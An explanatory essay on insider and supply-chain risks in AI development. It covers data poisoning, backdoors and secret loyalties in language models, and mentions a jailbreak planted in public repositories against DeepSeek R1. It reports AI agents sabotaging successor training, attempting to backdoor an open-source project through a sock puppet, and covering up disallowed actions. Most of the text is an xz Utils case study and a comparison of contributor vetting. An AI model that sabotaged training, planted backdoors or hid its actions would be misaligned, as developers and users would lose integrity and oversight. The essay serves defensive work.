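# Vetting contributors and insiders in AI development: lessons from open-source projects

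## What needs protecting in AI development, and from whom

An AI model is built from code, data and many training runs, and at each step someone has enough access to change the result. Many of these people work for the company that trains the model. Others are volunteers who maintain open-source software that the company's engineers download, or strangers whose web pages end up in the training data. AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, now do part of the work too. Vetting means deciding who gets this access and checking what they do with it.

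Open-source software projects have long experience of vetting contributors. An open-source project publishes its source code, and anyone may become a contributor by proposing a change to the code, data or documents. Contributors usually do this through a pull request, which is public while it waits for a reviewer to accept or reject it. Maintainers decide which changes go in and publish the releases, the numbered versions that users install. A contributor who does good work for long enough may receive commit rights, which allow them to put changes into the project without someone else merging them. Maintainers often know nothing about a contributor except the quality of their past work. Companies still build on these projects, because almost every program has dependencies, pieces of outside software that it downloads and runs as part of its own. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through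 something they already trust, such as a dependency. In the best-known recent case, a trusted contributor slipped a backdoor into two 2024 releases of xz Utils, a compression tool. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in software or a model that an attacker can trigger later.

### From code and data to a released model

Suppose a company wants a language model for office work and programming. Most companies keep the details of such projects private, so the numbers here come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Their makers published nearly everything, including 17 code repositories, 380 checkpoints and logs of 58 training runs.

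The company's engineers start with code, writing some of it and downloading the rest as dependencies. They pass it all through a build pipeline, the automated system that tests code, packages it and publishes releases. One person who edits the training program, or who maintains one of its dependencies, can slow a training run down or spoil it. An intern at ByteDance allegedly did something similar by tampering with code, according to press reports cited in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which describes a US intelligence research programme on backdoored models.

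Training data also needs protecting. The company gathers web text, program code and scientific papers, filters out what it does not want, and sets the proportions of each. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can change the original web page, edit the stored copy, or loosen a filter so that bad text gets through. Attackers can also target synthetic data, which other models generate. The K2 team generated about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of it, and anyone able to alter the generating model could alter all the text it produced.

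Pre-training then takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, across 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2 model. During training, the engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at a given moment, and every later stage starts from one of them. Someone with write access to the storage could replace a checkpoint with a doctored one. The K2 team averaged the last several checkpoints of most runs before continuing, so even one doctored file among them would have changed the average.

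Many developers now add a stage called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pre-training and post-training that uses less data than the first and more than the second. For the largest K2 model, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens, which were chosen more carefully than the pre-training data and included records of agents at work. People make more of the individual choices at this stage, and each choice covers a larger share of the data.

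Post-training shapes how the model behaves, often with orders of magnitude less data than pre-training. The K2 team trained five specialist versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning. In this process, the model attempts a task, a program called a verifier scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anyone who can edit the verifier can change what the model learns to do. The team then merged the five specialists into one model, which took a few minutes, and finished by training it to imitate demonstrations. Someone could swap a specialist or add a few demonstrations at this stage, and there would be little further training to undo the effect.

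Test results influence the choice of data, so an attacker has reason to tamper with the tests too. The company then either runs the finished model on its own computers for customers or makes an open-weight release, publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The K2 team also published 23 quantised builds, which are compressed copies for smaller machines, and somebody had to make and upload each of those files. Signing and provenance are the two main aids for people who download a model. Signing attaches a cryptographic mark that shows who released a file and that it has not changed since. Provenance is a verifiable record of where the file came from, what went into it and who or what made it. Signing without provenance protects only against changes made after the file is signed, since a company can sign a model that somebody corrupted months earlier.

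Language-model releases usually lack provenance information. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares the documentation of 41 releases. Of the 27 that were open-weight, five adequately described how the developers acquired their data, and none gave access to the training code. The other 14, which followed a fully open approach like K2's, all did.

### Making a model worse, or making it serve someone else

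Information security distinguishes confidentiality, which means keeping secrets, from integrity, which means preventing unauthorised changes to data and systems. In AI, theft of a model's parameters breaks confidentiality, and a backdoor in them breaks integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that companies and governments have paid far more attention to confidentiality. Most known insider cases also concern confidentiality. Reese and colleagues list accusations of theft against former employees of Tesla, Google and Yahoo, and the ByteDance intern is their only example of someone interfering with a model. The alleged bugging at OpenAI, which DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, also concerned secrets. The distinction matters when choosing controls, because a system that stops people from copying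 parameters out of the building does not stop an engineer from editing a training file in place.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable, or more expensive to run. Subversion, which they split into three grades, makes the model serve someone else.

- Systematic bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government's views. It shows up everywhere, so an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions.
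- Basic backdoors, which stay dormant until a trigger appears. The trigger can be a phrase, or a sign that the model is working on a particular organisation's code.
- Secret loyalties: trained-in, undisclosed tendencies to serve a particular person or organisation. In the sophisticated form that worries Banerjee and Aarne most, the model works out for itself how to advance that party's interests, with no trigger at all.

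They add that a backdoor and a secret loyalty may come from the same method of attack. The two differ in how much the model can do with what it has learned, so a poisoned dataset that causes a crude bias in one model could cause something much worse in a more capable successor. Early in 2026 they judged that models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf but might soon. By May, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presented narrow secret loyalties that researchers had trained into models for study.

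Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks outside the laboratory have begun. They cite a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safety training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Reese and colleagues ran detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on a widely used system. That finding is compatible with Banerjee and Aarne's account, and it is only mildly reassuring because the detectors work poorly on large models. The risk of sabotage is harder to judge. Banerjee and Aarne think states have little reason to attempt it yet, but a person with a grudge could do so without a strategic reason, and the ByteDance allegation is of sabotage by an intern.

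### Why the finished weights do not show it

A reviewer who finds a malicious line in source code can see who added it and when, and delete it. Even if a skilled attacker disguises the line, it remains in the code for reviewers to find.

Training leaves nothing so tidy. A model's weights, the numbers it has learned, change in small steps, and in the simplest form of training each step is

θ_new = θ_old − η × (1/B) × Σ ∇ℓ(x_i)

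Here θ is all the weights, η is the step size, and x_1 to x_B are the examples in the current batch. ∇ℓ(x_i) is the gradient, a list of how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on example i. The step adds up these lists and keeps only the total. One poisoned example therefore moves a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, mixed with the effects of every other example in the batch, and the next step starts from the combined result. No single one of the largest K2 model's 379 billion weights is the backdoor, and many different datasets could have produced much the same weights. Storing the batch, gradients and weights at every step would preserve the history, but Banerjee and Aarne expect the volume of storage to be a serious obstacle.

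Researchers have still tried to find backdoors by examining a model's weights. Reese and colleagues report that in the TrojAI programme, statistical analysis of weights worked best on small models with known clean models for comparison, and was much less effective on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger held up better but needs a lot of computation, and it is infeasible for language models because they accept so many possible inputs. No known method is certain to remove a backdoor, even after someone has found it. The programme's tests on language models date mostly from 2024, so newer tools may do better, and Banerjee and Aarne are somewhat more hopeful about methods that look inside a model. But no one can yet read a whole model the way one reads a program. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team studying the insides of neural networks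 at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has shifted from trying to understand them fully to nearer-term safety work.

Crude tampering with a model's weights is easier to catch than poisoned training data. Setting some weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise causes a sudden jump in error compared with the saved checkpoints. Poisoned data leaves no such trace, because the company's own training process changes the weights in the ordinary way. Much of the protection therefore has to come from controlling what data goes into training.

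### Which attacks need someone inside

Anyone can try to poison pre-training data, since so much of it comes from the public web. Researchers have planted backdoors with as few as 250 documents. But the attacker cannot tell whether the text will pass the filters, enter the training set or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack a "spray and pray" operation.

Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually takes inside access. An insider can also read the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks from the internet, not from colleagues. Their guess is plausible, though few outsiders can see what companies do. But some companies train on users' ratings, so a group of users could shift a model's behavior by giving bad answers a thumbs-up.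 Many also buy data from outside suppliers, whose staff have a kind of inside access without being employees of the company.

An attacker can combine the two routes. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, spies break into an AI company only to learn how its filters work, then post poisoned code in public repositories where the company will collect it. They need only read access inside the company, so a breach of confidentiality can enable an attack on integrity. A fully open project reveals how its filters work when it publishes its data tools, but outsiders may then spot what its own staff missed.

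### Four kinds of insider

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and notes that the definition also fits AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". In 2023 the British government's authority on personnel security adopted a much wider definition, covering everyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. The wider definition is more useful for designing controls, because controls should also cover cases that involve no betrayal, such as an engineer whose password is stolen. Here, an insider means any person, account or AI agent with legitimate access that could be used to do harm.

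| Kind of insider | Example | Intent when access began |
|---|---|---|
| Patient insider, who behaves well for months or years to earn access and then abuses it | The xz Utils contributor, who did about two years of useful work before releasing the backdoor | Hostile and hidden |
| Recruited or aggrieved employee | An engineer takes a foreign agency's money to add examples to a post-training dataset | Honest |
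| Honest person with a hijacked account | A pre-training engineer types a password into a fake login page | Honest, and still honest |
| AI agent | A coding agent quietly alters the training run that will produce its successor | Uncertain, even to its developer |

Which checks can help depends on the entry in the right-hand column. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from a British defence institute, separates measures taken before trusting someone, such as background checks, from those that continue afterwards, such as monitoring. A background check would find nothing on an employee who becomes disloyal two years later, or on one whose account an intruder takes over. It could in principle expose a patient insider, but that person will have prepared for it.

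AI agents are the newest potential threat. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists models that sabotage the training of the next generation among the threats developers should report on. Anthropic has tested for similar behavior by placing models in a fictional AI company and checking whether they secretly changed the work instead of refusing it or objecting. Lindsey writes that, outside such tests, Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed. Whether an agent "intends" harm in the human sense is disputed, and Martin and Mercer doubt it for several early examples. People guarding a training run don't need to settle this, because the altered code does the same damage whether or not the agent intended it.

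These four kinds describe how access comes to be misused, and a single sponsor may use several of them. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, partly because they can recruit employees as well as break in. They rate insiders acting for their own reasons, and terrorist groups, as moderately likely, and expect little threat from ordinary criminals, who earn more from theft and ransom. These are judgements, and too few incidents are known to test them.

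Senior executives need separate treatment, whichever kind of insider they might become. They can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence any internal review of it. Banerjee's follow-up essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, puts company leaders and senior technical staff at the top of the list alongside states, because these insiders can reach the training systems directly and will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also includes an AI company executive among the parties a model might secretly serve. The usual safeguard against a single bad actor is two-person review, which requires a second person to approve each change before it takes effect. It protects much less when the first person can fire the second. Junior researchers lack that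 authority, but they work with the data and the training runs every day, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that this work attracts far less notice than an executive's order.

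## How a patient insider took over xz Utils, step by step

The attacker behind the xz Utils backdoor spent more than two years doing routine work, which attracts little notice. Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, maintained xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, almost alone in his spare time. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two Linux distributions (complete operating systems assembled from thousands of separate programs).

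Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the human side of the attack from public emails and commits (recorded changes to a project's code). Most of the dates in this section come from it.

### From first patch to maintainer

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a patch that added a settings file for text editors. Other small patches followed, and they look harmless even in hindsight. Collin merged the first of them in February 2022. Tan's account on GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, was older than the patches. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, dates the account to January 2021.

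The pressure started in April 2022, when a "Jigar Kumar" complained that one of Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already merged four others. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow, wrote that he had too little time for the project, and mentioned that Tan might take a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered on 8 June that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems and other things limited what he could do, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens replied that he was sorry about Collin's health and suggested handing over part of the work. A day later Kumar asked why Tan could not commit the patch directly. By 29 June Collin was describing Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

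Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, fake identities run by someone who pretends to be several independent people. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Kaspersky's analysts found similar spelling mistakes in the messages from Kumar, Ens and Tan, and similar naming patterns in their free email addresses. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to explain otherwise. (In 2026 an AI agent under test used a sock puppet against a real project too, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reported.)

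Collin then handed over control in stages. In November 2022 he changed the address for bug reports so that they went to both him and Tan. By 30 December Tan had commit rights, since Tan was putting changes into the project directly. In March 2023 Tan built and published version 5.4.2, which Cox counts as Tan's first release, though another analysis puts the first three months earlier. Two days after 5.4.2, Tan became the contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, which gave Tan control of that page too.

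Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), later explained that Tan had access only to what was on GitHub. Collin alone controlled the older website and the older copy of the code. That limited the damage afterwards, but by 2024 people got the software from GitHub.

Two changes in mid-2023 prepared for the backdoor. In June, someone using the name "Hans Jansen" contributed code that used ifunc, a feature that lets a program choose between several versions of a function as it starts. The stated purpose was speed, but ifunc also gave the later backdoor a way to run early, before the system had locked certain tables in memory against changes. Collin reworked the code himself and Tan merged it. In July, Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch ifunc off in its tests, saying it clashed with one of the testing tools. According to Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*,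 a Google program checked that Tan was a listed contact with a history of contributions to xz and labelled the request ready to merge, and a person approved it soon after. OSS-Fuzz therefore accepted the change because of trust Tan had earned in xz, though nobody at OSS-Fuzz had vetted Tan.

Neither change was malicious by itself. Cox acknowledges that both could have been innocent, though Jansen has no other known online presence and returned in March 2024 to promote the backdoored version.

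### Where the attacker hid the backdoor

The target was sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify sshd so that it can report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises everything else on the machine. Systemd's library loaded the xz library, so code in xz ran inside sshd. Unmodified sshd does not use xz. The backdoor replaced a function that sshd uses to check login keys, then ran commands sent by whoever held one particular private key. Nobody else could use the backdoor or easily detect it by probing a server.

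The attacker had to get this code into a public project without anyone reading it, and split it into two parts.

Tan hid most of the backdoor in test files. A compression program needs sample compressed files for testing, including deliberately damaged ones, and xz had a folder of them long before Tan arrived. A note in the folder already explained that many of the files were made by hand, byte by byte, so there was no source code to compare them with. On 23 February 2024 Tan added more files, which contained disguised program code. To a reviewer, a damaged archive and a disguised program both look like meaningless bytes. Cox remarks in a companion piece, *The xz attack shell script*, that the same code would have looked suspicious as an ordinary program file.

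The test files did nothing until a script unpacked them, and that script was only in the release archive, never in the project's repository, the public store of its code and history. Maintainers of older projects written in C often generate extra build scripts on their own computer and add them to the archive to make the software easier to build. Tan altered one of those scripts in the archive for version 5.6.0, released on 24 February. Distributions that built from the archive got the backdoor, while a person reading the repository would have found some inert test files. The script also acted only when certain Linux packages were being built for one family of processors, which made it less likely that an investigator would reproduce the problem.

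Tan, the attacker, signed both backdoored archives. The signatures were valid and correctly identified Tan as the person who had released the files.

### How Andres Freund found it

Within days, users of one distribution reported crashes, apparently from an ordinary bug in the ifunc code. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, then started giving warnings caused by the backdoor. Meanwhile, a developer had proposed that systemd stop loading xz's library by default, which would have closed the backdoor's route into sshd. Cox mentions security researcher Kevin Beaumont's suggestion that this proposal made the attacker hurry.

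On 9 March Tan replaced two of the test files and released version 5.6.1, which stopped the warnings. Tan wrote in the commit message that the original files had been generated from random data, and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them. Later that month Jansen asked Debian to adopt the new version, and two more previously unknown accounts supported the request. When a Debian developer objected to how the update was being made, one of those accounts complained about the "policy debate" and asked, "can this just be fixed?" Debian updated on 27 March.

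Freund was a Microsoft engineer who worked on the PostgreSQL database, and he said he was not a security researcher. Over several weeks, he had noticed that logins on his Debian machines were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), the message that made the attack public on 29 March, he reported that a rejected login took 0.3 seconds before the update and 0.8 seconds after it. He had also seen the Valgrind warnings. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, then traced the problem to xz's own releases.

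*Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, lists Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux among the systems that had distributed the bad versions. These were mostly test editions, and Arch does not modify sshd in the way the attack needed. Nobody has found evidence that the attacker ever used the backdoor. Some package systems make it hard to go back to an older version, so Debian shipped the old code under the number "5.6.1+really5.4.5". Debian also paused its builds to reinstall the build machines. Collin published clean releases at the end of May.

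Freund found the backdoor because it was slow. No control in place at the time had raised an alarm, and a somewhat faster backdoor could have reached the stable versions of Linux that companies run.

### Eight malicious commits among hundreds

In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined 1,020 commits, 307 mailing-list messages and the project's GitHub activity, and classified Tan's work line by line. They found only eight malicious commits. Most of Tan's changes, counted in lines, were to documentation and translations. Such work requires little knowledge of the code, rarely gets close review, and keeps a contributor visible to everyone on the project.

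In 2022 Tan mostly wrote code. In 2023 Tan took over Collin's work of answering users, announcing releases and looking after the build system. Tan also replaced Collin's contact address with a new one in the form for reporting problems. Przymus and Durieux believe that Tan created the project's GitHub organisation and therefore owned it, although Cox says Tan joined an existing one. Przymus and Durieux also suspect that Tan used grammar checkers and automatic translation to produce so much. Since language models now do this sort of work easily, they suggest crediting automated changes to the tool, so that nobody builds a reputation on them.

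Collin's own review, on the website of Tukaani, the project that xz belongs to, goes through the commits month by month, and its most common verdict is "OK". Some of Tan's work was good, some was clumsy and needed tidying, and Collin had asked for two large changes to the decoder. In a few places he writes that he disliked a change but "gave in" because Tan kept insisting. Collin also explains some details that outsiders had taken for clues. For example, certain commits have odd time zones because the two men sometimes recorded work under each other's names by agreement.

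In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) tested whether software could have picked Tan out, searching xz and 19 similar projects for people who merged their own pull requests without review soon after joining. Tan first did so after 10 months and did it 24 times in all. Of 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, the final search returned Tan and three innocent people. One of the three looked more suspicious than Tan by these measures, with a first unreviewed merge after two months and 43 in total. That person had taken over a project called PCRE2 after meeting the previous maintainer face to face, and worked for a company that confirmed this on its website. Nealon knew Tan was guilty and adjusted the filters after seeing early results, so the search would probably do less well on an unknown attacker. It could still help in deciding whom to ask about.

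Nobody has identified the person or people behind Tan. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024) calls the backdoor a nation-state attack, and Fortune (2024) wrote that it was probably state-sponsored. These are inferences from the patience and skill involved. Mastronardi's book about the case, *Half a Second* (2026), argues that the culprit may never be known. Kaspersky's analysts noticed that Tan made the malicious commits at unusual hours, which might mean that a second person was using the account or that Tan was in a rush. They also considered whether Tan was an honest maintainer whom others manipulated in early 2024, but that seems unlikely given the emails of 2022. Freund also thought a hijacked account was the less likely explanation, because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes with several people during the attack.

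### Which controls might have stopped it

Lins and colleagues divide the attack into five stages (building trust, preparation, injecting the backdoor, deployment and exploitation) and ask how far known security measures could have countered them. They wrote within weeks of the discovery and call their analysis preliminary. It is still fairly sound, though some of the measures fit this attack much better than others.

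Their first suggestion is mandatory two-person review, which GitHub can enforce. This would have stopped Tan from merging changes without review, but no reviewer could have read the test files. The reviewer would also have been Collin, who had already missed two parts of the attack. He had reworked the ifunc code, and he is listed as the committer of a change in which a stray full stop silently disabled a security feature called Landlock. Cox wondered whether Tan had forged that entry, but Collin's review found no sign of forged commits.

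They also consider checking a contributor's identity before promotion to maintainer. Debian does a version of this for its members, and the European Union has a legal framework for proving identity online. But an attacker can steal an identity or pay to use a real person's. State agencies routinely pay for false identities, so the check would mostly deter smaller attackers. It would also put some honest people at risk, such as those who write privacy software under hostile governments.

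Stronger logins and signed commits protect against somebody who steals a maintainer's account, but Tan did not need to steal one. Lins and colleagues also recommend public logs of every release, which have a similar limit. These logs reveal releases that the rightful owner did not make, and Tan was a rightful owner who published openly. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* argues that such logs would have made the backdoor significantly harder to activate, but this overstates what a log can do against an attacker who is willing to appear in it.

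The proposals about releases come closest to addressing the attack. If a public build pipeline had produced the archive, the altered script would have had to be somewhere in the repository, where people could at least have seen it. Distributions could also build straight from the repository, but Lins and colleagues found that only 10 of 61 Debian packages that internet-facing servers depend on used the archives that the hosting site generates automatically. For nine, they could not work out where the code had come from. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) explains that simply comparing the archive with the repository does not solve this, because the two often differ for good reasons and some maintainers consider the difference a feature. Malka instead proposes building the software from both and comparing the results, a use of reproducible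 builds. His own distribution, NixOS, normally prefers the automatic archives, but it had shipped the bad version too because it needs xz before it has the tools to build from the repository.

Sandboxing, which confines a piece of code so it cannot affect the rest of the program, would have kept xz's code away from sshd's login functions. Web browsers routinely use sandboxing, but it takes a lot of custom work for each program, and in this case it was simpler for systemd to stop loading the library. Lins and colleagues also raise the possibility of prosecuting attackers, but accept that states seldom apply the relevant laws to intelligence services.

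The table lists these controls alongside the steps of the attack. The costs are judgements for a project like xz in 2022, which had one tired volunteer and no budget.

| Step in the attack | Control that might have broken it | Cost to a one-person volunteer project |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless patches earn trust | Identity check or a meeting in person before promotion | Some travel or paperwork, and the risk of losing the only willing helper |
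| Unknown accounts demand a new maintainer | An outside body, such as a foundation, that the maintainer can consult | Little, if a foundation will take on so small a project |
| Tan merges changes alone | Mandatory review by a second person | High: each maintainer must wait for the other, and work stops if one is ill |
| Tan takes over bug reports, website and GitHub organisation | The original maintainer keeps ownership and reads a copy of every report | Low to set up, but he keeps chores that he wanted to give away |
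| Tan has OSS-Fuzz switch off a test | Google asks a second maintainer before reducing any test | A few minutes per request |
| Code hidden in test files | Accept test files only with a readable program that generates them | Moderate: someone has to recreate the old handmade files |
| Script added only to the release archive | A public build pipeline makes every release | Some days of setup, then upkeep |
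| Sock puppets press distributions to update | Distributions build from the repository, or build twice and compare | Almost none, because the distributions do the work |
| xz's code runs inside sshd | Distributions and systemd remove the unneeded dependency | None |

Mandatory review would have required the most work from Collin, and it would probably not have caught the payload. The last two controls, building from the repository and leaving out unneeded libraries, would have required almost no work from him, and either could have stopped the attack no matter how well Tan had deceived him. Organisations that used his software could have applied both. An AI company is in the same position with most of the code it downloads. It cannot vet the maintainers of every dependency, but it can build from the repository and keep libraries it does not need out of its training systems.

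### Less patient imitators

In April 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation warned that the xz takeover might not be an isolated case. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam report in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* that OpenJS had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders wanted OpenJS to update one of its popular JavaScript projects to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities", and asked to become maintainers despite having contributed almost nothing. OpenJS gave none of them access. Its team saw the same pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and alerted their leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

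Some of the alert's warning signs fit the xz case well: strangers who endorse one another, files that no human can read, and false urgency. The alert also advises maintainers to notice when a conversation leaves them feeling inadequate, since the other person may intend that. It also cites a 2021 change to a different project, libarchive, in which Tan replaced a safe text-printing function with a less safe one, and treats this as a test of who would notice. That example is weaker, because Lins and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the change had anything to do with the backdoor.

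Bachmeyer (2024), replying on the mailing list where Freund had announced the discovery, doubted that the same people had sent the OpenJS emails, because Tan had contributed for months before seeking any power, whereas these writers asked for it at the start. He took them for ordinary criminals who had read about xz and lacked the patience to copy the attack properly. His is the more natural reading, and it means that the refusals are weak evidence of how OpenJS would fare against an attacker as patient as Tan. According to the alert itself, its technical recommendations "will not thwart a persistent social engineering attack".

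### Could a volunteer have been expected to stop this?

Many people concluded from xz that it is unreasonable to ask volunteers to defend against an intelligence service. A determined group can always put in more hours than one person with a day job. Przymus and Durieux add that the signs that look suspicious in hindsight, such as unusual energy and quickly growing expertise, also describe a very good new contributor. A maintainer who treats everyone with these traits as a spy will drive good contributors away.

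xz had one developer, little traffic and a small community, which Przymus and Durieux think was part of its appeal to the attacker. The 2022 emails directly exploited Collin's exhaustion. Three rested maintainers could have ignored Kumar's demand for a new one as the complaint of an impatient user. But Collin had said in public that something had to change because he could not keep up, and Tan was the only person offering to help.

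Each side is right about a different part of the attack. Collin's exhaustion largely explains how Tan got access, but not why nobody saw the backdoor. Collin was working hard on the project alongside Tan in early 2024 and still missed it, as did the people who packaged xz for Debian, Fedora and NixOS. More maintainers would probably have slowed the attacker down or sent them to a different project, and many other projects have a single tired maintainer.

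So the remedy has to reach beyond any one project. CISA staff wrote that the burden should not fall on an individual maintainer and that companies that use open-source software should contribute money or developer time, Cybersecurity Dive reported. An expert quoted by the Atlantic Council called the lack of support for maintenance open source's Achilles heel. According to Mastronardi, money has so far gone mainly to the large, visible projects. It would help small ones because a paid maintainer has time to review changes and, as Lins and colleagues point out, is more expensive to bribe.

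Developer time is a more awkward gift, because to Collin a helpful engineer on loan from a company looks much like Jia Tan, a stranger with useful patches who will eventually want commit rights. The company can at least vouch for its engineer by name, which nobody could do for Tan. An AI developer that depends on a small library could lend its maintainer an engineer on those terms. It could also avoid sending the maintainer impatient emails, since genuine complaints make fake ones believable. Among its own staff, it should look for components that depend on one overworked person. An engineer who alone looks after a data filter or the checkpoint storage will welcome a colleague's offer to take it over and will find it hard to refuse.

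## Admitting contributors and granting them commit rights

Lasse Collin decided alone to trust Jia Tan, with no procedure to follow. Larger projects do have procedures, which can test a contributor's identity, competence or intent. A test of identity establishes that the contributor is a real person whom the project could find again, and a test of competence establishes that they can do the work. A test of intent would establish what they plan to do with their access. Tan was an attacker but also a capable programmer, so a procedure that tested only competence would have admitted Tan more readily than an honest beginner.

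### How four projects decide whom to trust

Debian is strict because a full member can normally upload a new version of any package in the distribution. Debian expects such applicants to have maintained packages for at least six months already, for example with the help of a sponsor, a member who checks their work and uploads it for them. Debian's *Applicant's Checklist* describes what happens next:

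1. A member who has worked with the applicant sends a signed email of support, covering the applicant's background, work so far and plans.
2. The Front Desk, the team that runs the process, looks at what the applicant has contributed and assigns an application manager.
3. The application manager checks the applicant's identity. The applicant needs a cryptographic key that at least two members have signed.
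4. The applicant explains their own view of free software and applies Debian's procedures to concrete situations.
5. The applicant submits examples of their work and answers questions about it.
6. The Front Desk checks the manager's report for formal problems, and the Debian Account Managers make the final decision, sometimes after a phone call.

Signing somebody's key means confirming that it belongs to them, and members normally do this face to face. Debian's *Applying to Become a Member* permits other kinds of identity check only "as an absolute exception". It also describes the process as verifying applicants' identity and intentions as well as their skill. Only step 4 comes close to testing intentions, and an applicant can prepare for it by reading what Debian publishes about its values.

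If Tan had applied to join Debian, Tan would have found a supporter and passed the technical questions. Getting a key signed would have been harder, because that requires meeting Debian members and nobody is known to have met Tan. An intelligence agency could send an officer with false papers, but two members would then remember the officer's face. The attacker did not need to join, because Debian's own members packaged xz and distributed it.

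The Linux kernel has no application process for contributors. They email their patches to whoever maintains the relevant part, such as a file system. That maintainer passes the good ones to a more senior maintainer, and Linus Torvalds, who started the project, merges the results. Everyone who handles a patch along the way adds a sign-off line with their name, certifying that they may submit the code under the kernel's licence. These lines record who handled the patch, but nobody checks the names against identity documents. Identity matters more for more senior roles. Developers who want an account on the kernel's own servers need a cryptographic key that other kernel developers have signed, and Torvalds expects maintainers to cryptographically sign what they send him.

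Tan nearly joined this hierarchy. According to Cox's timeline, on 20 March 2024 Collin sent the kernel developers patches that would have listed Tan beside him as a maintainer of the kernel's xz code. Freund exposed the backdoor nine days later. Tan would still have needed someone more senior to forward each patch, but that person would have had good reason to rely on Tan's judgement of xz code.

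At the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred projects, each project's management committee votes on whether to give a candidate commit rights. The committee discusses the candidate in private and usually requires at least three votes in favour and none against. New committers sign an agreement with their legal name, though they may use a pseudonym in public. Sock puppets could not have changed the result of such a vote, because only committee members' votes count. Collin would also have shared the decision with colleagues, but they would have judged Tan on the same useful patches, and a signature on a form is weak evidence of identity. Apache also asks three committee members to build and approve each release, but the script in the xz archive activated only when someone was building certain Linux packages, so an ordinary test build would have looked normal.

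Vouch is much newer and does a smaller job. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto introduced it in February 2026 to deal with a flood of worthless AI-written pull requests (Willison, 2026). Each project keeps a text file of usernames, in which a minus sign before a name means that the project has denounced that person, optionally with a reason (Hashimoto [mitchellh], *Vouch*). When a stranger opens a pull request, an automatic check looks for their name in the file and can close the request if the name is missing. Only people with write access can vouch for anyone, so a newcomer cannot bring in friends.

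Vouch's list is deliberately easy to join. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* quotes Hashimoto's advice to "introduce yourself like any normal human social environment", which Tan could have done on the first day. This is not a serious weakness, because Vouch controls only who may propose a change, and a reviewer still decides whether to merge it. The riskier feature lets projects read one another's lists and accept anyone another project has vouched for. Google's OSS-Fuzz made a similar mistake when it accepted Tan's request because of Tan's standing in xz.

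| Procedure | Identity | Competence | Intent | Would "Jia Tan" have passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian membership | Strong: two members sign the key, normally in person | Strong | Weak: answers about values | Only by sending someone to meet members |
| Linux kernel maintainer | Moderate: signed keys for senior people, names alone for others | Strong | None beyond past conduct | Probably, on Collin's recommendation |
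| Apache committer | Weak: a signed agreement | Strong | Weak: the voters' impressions | Probably |
| Vouch | None | None | Weak: a short introduction | Yes, at once |

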